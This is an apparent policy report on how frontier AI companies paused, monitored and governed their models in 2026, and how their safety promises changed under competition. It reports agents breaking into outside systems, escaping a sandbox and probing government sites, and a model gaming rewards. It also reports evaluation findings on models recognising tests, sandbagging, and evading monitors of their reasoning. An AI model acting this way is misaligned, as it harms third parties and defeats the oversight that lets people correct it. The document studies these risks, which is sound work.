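The company was already holding back other work because of the July break-in. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The table draws on OpenAI's statements up to 1 September.

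| Work | How long it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed fairly quickly, but many were still waiting on 18 August | Runs that met the new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, after the two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
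| Internal work on Astra | From 7 August, until each project met the new rules | Work that already met them |
| Some small experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | The largest run |

If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI traced the break-in on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI paused some kinds of training and slowed others, but never stopped developing frontier models.

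OpenAI also put stronger barriers between the agents, the internet and its own networks. New monitors scan a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is much better than the days that passed in July, but even that delay could matter, because more than 50 agents had joined the July message board within a few hours of its first message.

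Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The percentage is based on the computing those models use, not on OpenAI's total.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first warning. Some organisations got access at once, and The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

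OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### What the tests of Astra left uncertain

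One of OpenAI's new tests, a honeypot based on the July incident, gave models very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the target in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model behaves reliably elsewhere.

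AISI got a less reassuring result with a different simulation. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently helped, but if real tests produced the lower rate, 10,000 agents would still carry out about 40 attacks.

The test results might not show how Astra would behave outside a simulation, because it often considered whether the simulation was real and sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But a test could just as easily understate the danger, since a model might behave well because it knows somebody is watching.

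Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but it had only three days to test. It concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor. When researchers told it to underperform on purpose, it could evade monitors built to detect this. In one set of tests, it followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over its written reasoning could hide more from people reading that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade its monitors,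 and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

OpenAI judged that better alignment justified release despite weaker monitoring. But much of the evidence for better alignment comes from tests Astra may recognise, or from monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's most realistic comparison used 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The gap remained when researchers excluded cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is better evidence than an artificial puzzle would provide, although the monitor still relied on what the models wrote.

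### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had taken a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April. Because of the model's abilities, it gave access only to selected partners, through a programme for protecting important software called Project Glasswing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges in AISI's tests. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

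Anthropic gave only chosen partners access to its Mythos model, but within days it was investigating reports that outsiders had got in through a contractor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The company had no evidence of harm to its core systems, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. A short list of partners still greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, but the developer has to trust the security of every partner and contractor.

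Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI sold Astra but restricted its most dangerous skills. Anthropic therefore gave up more potential customers, although its work with important partners also had commercial value. Anthropic may also have been in a good position to wait. The next best model in AISI's simulated attack was also Anthropic's, and the race models discussed earlier predict that a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious.

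By the end of August, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Ordinary customers could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, while selected partners could use Mythos 5 without them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* observes that such arrangements leave ordinary business customers a step behind what the laboratories know their models can do.

### How much cost the developers accepted

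Anthropic had made some sacrifices before the public knew of any break-in. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures also made commercial sense, since a model that cheats is a worse product and thieves might steal a valuable model. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and most had resumed by the end of August.

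OpenAI's response changed more sharply. After agents took over an internal service in early July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within about two days. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until late August. The later incident was more serious, so publicity may not explain the whole difference. But agents had already got past OpenAI's controls in the earlier one, and a longer stop then might have prevented the attack.

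The costs were modest for companies of this size. The first section's illustration assumed that a six-month delay would cost a developer 3 percent of its value. At that rate, stopping everything for six weeks would cost about 0.7 percent, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. The extra computing power for monitoring could cost more over time, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it.

A frontier developer will evidently delay valuable work for several weeks, without an agreement with its rivals, when it recognises a specific danger. In each case, though, the engineers knew roughly what they had to repair before they could restart. A developer that stopped because nobody knew how to align a much more capable model would not know what to repair, and could not tell its investors when the delay would end.

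## What had developers promised, and did competition weaken the promises?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided how long to stop only after something had gone wrong. Years earlier, both had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Several frameworks have included a promise to stop, but companies have since qualified or withdrawn some of those promises.

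### How a conditional promise works

Developers who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. They name a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each developer promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if one of its models reaches that threshold. The promise doesn't depend on when this happens, so a developer who expects it in two years can make the same promise as one who expects it in twenty.

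The developer must then find out whether a model has reached the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three common methods. The quickest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model does better, experts can test whether it supplies a skill whose absence stops most amateurs, such as laboratory technique. The most direct method is to have novices attempt a simulation of much of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much further those with the model get.

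A conditional promise costs little to make. In the first section's illustration, a six-month delay cost 3 percent of a company's value. A developer that sees a one in ten chance of having to delay would expect the promise to cost 0.3 percent. Once a model reaches the threshold, the cost is the full 3 percent, and more if rivals use the time to overtake the company. The company then has its strongest reason to revise the promise, and it can do so because it wrote the framework itself.

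### What the companies promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer that joins the leader no longer gains by skimping on safety to beat it, so the promise would have removed much of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious, and it promised nothing if a careless project was ahead.

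Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes another passage, in which Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

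OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they included conditions for halting development, and that the companies might update the policies as they learned more.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a joint promise to governments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. OpenAI wrote in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) that it remained committed to the promise.

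In its February 2025 framework, Meta made one of the plainest promises, saying "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. Google DeepMind was less definite. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, if a DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, the company would prepare a response plan for its governance bodies to approve.

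OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had two thresholds. A model at the High level needed safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. This promise covered the period before release, when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The critics thought the framework left too much open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, praised the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misalignment inside the company. But it complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it covered only specific dangers that people could name and measure.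 The events of 2026 partly support him, because OpenAI stopped training in July over the break-in, before it had told the public that any model might be Critical.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Most of these texts also made an exception in case a rival behaved badly, but the Seoul promise did not. The table shows the exceptions in the order the companies wrote them.

| Text | How a rival's conduct could loosen the duty | Conditions on using the exception |
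|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI need not help a leading project that neglects safety | None set out |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
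| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules | None set out |
| Meta, February 2025 | The thresholds count only dangers that Meta's model would "uniquely enable" | None set out |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusted requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

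Meta's wording could work as an exception, though Meta did not present it as one. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything.

Anthropic made its exception much broader within about a year. The 2023 version concerned a rogue state and imminent catastrophe, but the 2024 version could apply to an ordinary competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if someone else was already creating the danger, its own models would add only a little to it.

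OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but also said OpenAI might adjust its requirements in response to rivals. OpenAI said it would "first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

Those conditions are stricter than DeepMind's, but they still allow small increases in risk to add up. Suppose one careless developer's system creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and each similar system after it adds one percentage point. Four more developers could each decide that one point was not a meaningful increase. Together they would raise the risk from 5 to 9 percent, and each could say it had kept its promise.

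A company also knows much more about its own safeguards than about a rival's. So two equally careful developers could each conclude that the other lacked comparable safeguards, and both could lower their standards.

Some kind of exception is still reasonable. In an assurance game, a company's promise to hold back if its rivals do, and to race if they race, could encourage them to hold back, as long as they can see the promise and believe both parts of it. The exceptions in the 2025 frameworks explained when a company might relax its commitments, but gave much less detail about what it would do if its rivals were careful.

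### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version without the general duty to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy required particular safeguards at each level of capability, whatever other companies did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

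Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons, one of which was that thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

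Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its future safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

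Competition was more prominent in what Anthropic told journalists. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

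Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. But Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make the promise harmful.

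Many readers had understood the old policy as a firm commitment. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises and invited him to hold Anthropic to it. The post he was answering conceded that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

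Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He preferred that it withdraw the commitments openly rather than break them silently later or, worse, change them quietly just before a release. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't restore the commitments' value to other companies. In the higher-danger game described earlier, a developer needed to be 75 percent sure of its rival before it slowed down. A promise that a developer can withdraw when competition grows will rarely make its rivals that confident.

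Anthropic is right that its old policy led to better safeguards. To meet its own standard, the company built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. It says the burden was reasonable. So the conditional promise worked where a company could keep it without much difficulty or outside help. Anthropic rewrote the promise before facing a requirement that might have stopped the company for a long time.

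### When Anthropic still has to wait

The policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to be doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold.

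In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example loses little by following a similar rule.

The second case applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can contain catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

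Anthropic's promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case, or one in which Anthropic can't tell whether its rivals are careful. If Anthropic had four close rivals, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful and able to prove it, the promise's condition would be met only 41 percent of the time. Better ways for companies to check on one another would therefore make the existing promise apply more often.

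Under a third clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic would make "a significant effort" to catch up but would not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic can still choose to stop in other cases, and since April it has said in its policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. That is a much weaker promise than a commitment to stop. Anthropic did pause its riskier training tasks for several weeks after the July incidents, although no clause required it to.

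The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic thinks the danger from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that reason plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company.

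Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. They can publish their disagreements. These rules make a decision to continue easier to examine, but Anthropic does not have to follow the experts' advice.

Anthropic had been changing its policy since 2024, and competition does not explain every change. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between some full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. In May 2025, the month it put the stricter safeguards into use, it dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that theft by a few employees mattered little to the dangers those safeguards addressed. Other revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding a threshold for AI research and giving the Trust more power.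 Each change had a plausible reason, but Anthropic always made the final decision about its own obligations.

### Less time for testing

A threshold can protect people only if the developer has time to find out whether a model has reached it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, under pressure to release models quickly and keep its lead. Some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months.

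OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its new framework, published a few days later, relied more on automated tests to keep up with faster product development, though OpenAI said it had not abandoned human testing.

Automation can make up for some of the lost time. A computer can ask thousands of questions overnight, and a small improvement on an earlier model may not need six months of study. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that quick automated tests "often don't provide full insight" into what a model can do. Studies with experts or novices take longer and give better evidence about real harm. A company that shortens the schedule is likely to lose the tests that could best show whether a model is over the threshold.

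Outside testers were still working quickly in 2026, when Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. This can't be compared directly with the six months for GPT-4, because Apollo was only one of several groups. A fair comparison would need the total staff time and computing power used to test each model.

Testers may run out of useful tests even when they have enough time. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Samuel Hammond says that METR could not evaluate how well models work on their own beyond 13 hours. Another month with the same tasks would not solve that problem.

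People involved have given good evidence that competition shortened testing at OpenAI in early 2025, but the evidence for the industry since then is much thinner. The evidence fits the theory, because a rival can see a late product more easily than a missing test.

### Senator Sanders asks three companies to keep their word

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and told them to pause AI development. All three companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computers. Sanders also cited that week's news that somebody had used AI to create new viruses. He quoted each company's promise, added "That moment is here", and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

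The promises were weaker than his letter suggests. The sentence he quoted from Anthropic was from 2023, and the company had withdrawn it six months before he wrote. Meta had promised to stop only if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. The contractor's mistake that caused Meta's own incident was alarming but easy to fix.

Sanders's case was strongest against OpenAI, which had just announced that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. On a narrow reading, this kept its promise, which was to halt work on the dangerous model only until it had suitable safeguards. Sanders wanted all three companies to stop building more powerful AI, but OpenAI had never promised to do that if one model was dangerous. However, OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models undefined until it needed them, so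 it could end its halt by writing a standard and deciding that it had met it.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's precautions and noted that the company had no interest in a long pause. Sanders also described the July letter from the companies' scientists as a call for "a pause button", but most of its signers wanted pacing instead. Sanders's own letter showed that an outsider can embarrass companies by quoting a voluntary promise but can't make them agree that its conditions apply.

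### OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels that had been only hypothetical when it was written.

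OpenAI said it needed rules for the whole of training as well as for release, because developing and testing models internally became more dangerous as the models became more capable. It did not mention rivals as a reason for the rewrite. It acknowledged that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Unlike Anthropic in February, OpenAI was adding requirements, and doing so after a public failure.

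OpenAI then published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, a day before the White House Accord, a further set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI now thought a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the structured arguments that a risk is acceptable used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

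Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a process OpenAI recommends, in which the team behind a training run first explains its training methods, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the first team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

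OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This approach is broader than a list of dangerous abilities and could catch an ordinary model that has learned to cheat, which the 2025 thresholds might have missed.

Both companies have now moved away from fixed lists of safeguards towards arguments about whether a particular system is safe. This approach can cover dangers nobody foresaw, but it brings back the disagreement that thresholds were supposed to avoid. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". An optimist and a pessimist could once have signed the same rule about biological weapons, but they are much less likely to accept the same argument that a new model won't deceive them.

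OpenAI's vetoes should help with this inside the company, because the most worried reviewer decides. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, a single decision-maker wrongly went ahead 16 percent of the time. If three reviewers all have to agree, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls to about 3 percent. If self-interest also makes each of them underestimate the risk by 5 points, the rate rises to about 11 percent. Adding a reviewer from outside the company, with the same veto and no stake in its success, would lower it again.

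## Did developers slow down in 2026 after their leaders said they should?

By mid-September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies had said publicly that development should slow, although no safety framework required them to. The rest of the year is only a partial test of whether shared concern leads to caution, because the leaders did not agree on how large the danger was and only twelve weeks passed between their statements and early December.

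### From the June warning to the September agreement

On 4 June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause. OpenAI replied that governments must decide. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic argued in research from the same month that its Claude models already wrote most of the code its engineers added to the company's software. It warned that if this kept speeding up research, nobody had the tools to control the pace.

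The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and Meta's chief scientist were among its signatories. The letter asked for the means to slow development but did not call for a slowdown. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted rules that applied to every company at once and a neutral party to check compliance.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and other warnings soon followed. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as wanting somebody else to step in. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to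 his staff about a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. While OpenAI was considering this pause, it was struggling to keep up with demand for Astra, its newest model. Customers were using so much computing power on Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other AI leaders supported him the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei published. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

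Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

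The four leaders had made very different commitments. In their remarks, Musk and Hassabis did not name anything their companies would do. Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. That went further than OpenAI's reply in June.

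Even Amodei's September plan did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. The plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators, which could be expected soon. The limits on speed came in the second and third steps, which required other companies and then other governments to take part. Amodei also warned that progress would "still seem fast".

### What the companies gave up

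OpenAI and Anthropic both later delayed some of their work. The table lists the main steps they took or announced from 12 September to the end of November.

| When | Company | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | OpenAI | Ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 | Too much safety work to do |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised embedded evaluators employee-like access | To let outsiders verify its safety practices |
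| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models | Agents had escaped controls or behaved unexpectedly |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model's pretraining until at least January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models help to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit |

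OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale disappointed investors who had hoped for a very large one. Altman said the company could do its safety work better while private. That is believable, since shareholders in a listed company may object to delays. But postponing a share sale does not slow a model's development, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for waiting.

Anthropic, by contrast, chose to delay training its latest AI model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record. It announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Nobody can attribute one day's rise to one announcement, but investors evidently did not punish the company for the delay.

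OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months. On 25 September it said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched federal government websites in ways nobody had asked for. Hours later it stopped training its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. In November it attributed the pause to a different incident, in which an agent had escaped from a training sandbox.

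Anthropic's delay is more interesting because Amodei says no incident, actual or suspected, prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

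He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. By that measure the delay is a real concession, but six weeks is a short time to solve a research problem.

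Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause was a real delay. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause because it would be such a serious deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which would be harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

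The 14-day wait slows progress much less. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and that Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small first step. If a new model made researchers 10 percent faster than the last one, waiting two weeks to use it would set them back by less than a day and a half.

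Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

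### What they released in the meantime

The companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn.

| Company | Before 12 September | After 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (by July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra (by November) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (7 April, for selected partners), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (by July) | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
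| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (by early August) | Muse Wonder (12 October), Muse Ember (by 9 November) |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* appeared 58 days after Amodei's essay. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, then ranked Fable 5.2 first. In November, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, was not one of the four leaders who spoke on 12 September, and Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October.

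Release dates are a poor measure of what the companies decided in September, because a model released in November had probably finished most of its training before the leaders spoke. Anthropic's delay should affect releases only in 2027, when its next model would otherwise have been ready.

The comparison with the summer is also unfair because the US government was restricting access to models at the time. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. If releases became more frequent in the autumn, fewer government restrictions could explain some of the increase.

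### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

A better measure is how quickly a company's models improve, including unreleased ones. Anthropic let METR, the evaluation group that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, examine this. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

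METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear answers, so a computer can score them. The estimate is less informative about messy work, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

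The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave answers between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

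METR was very uncertain but guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A company could therefore keep within a limit on computing power meant to slow development and still speed up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

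Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have reason to withhold such information whether it was worried about the pace of AI or protecting its lead. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

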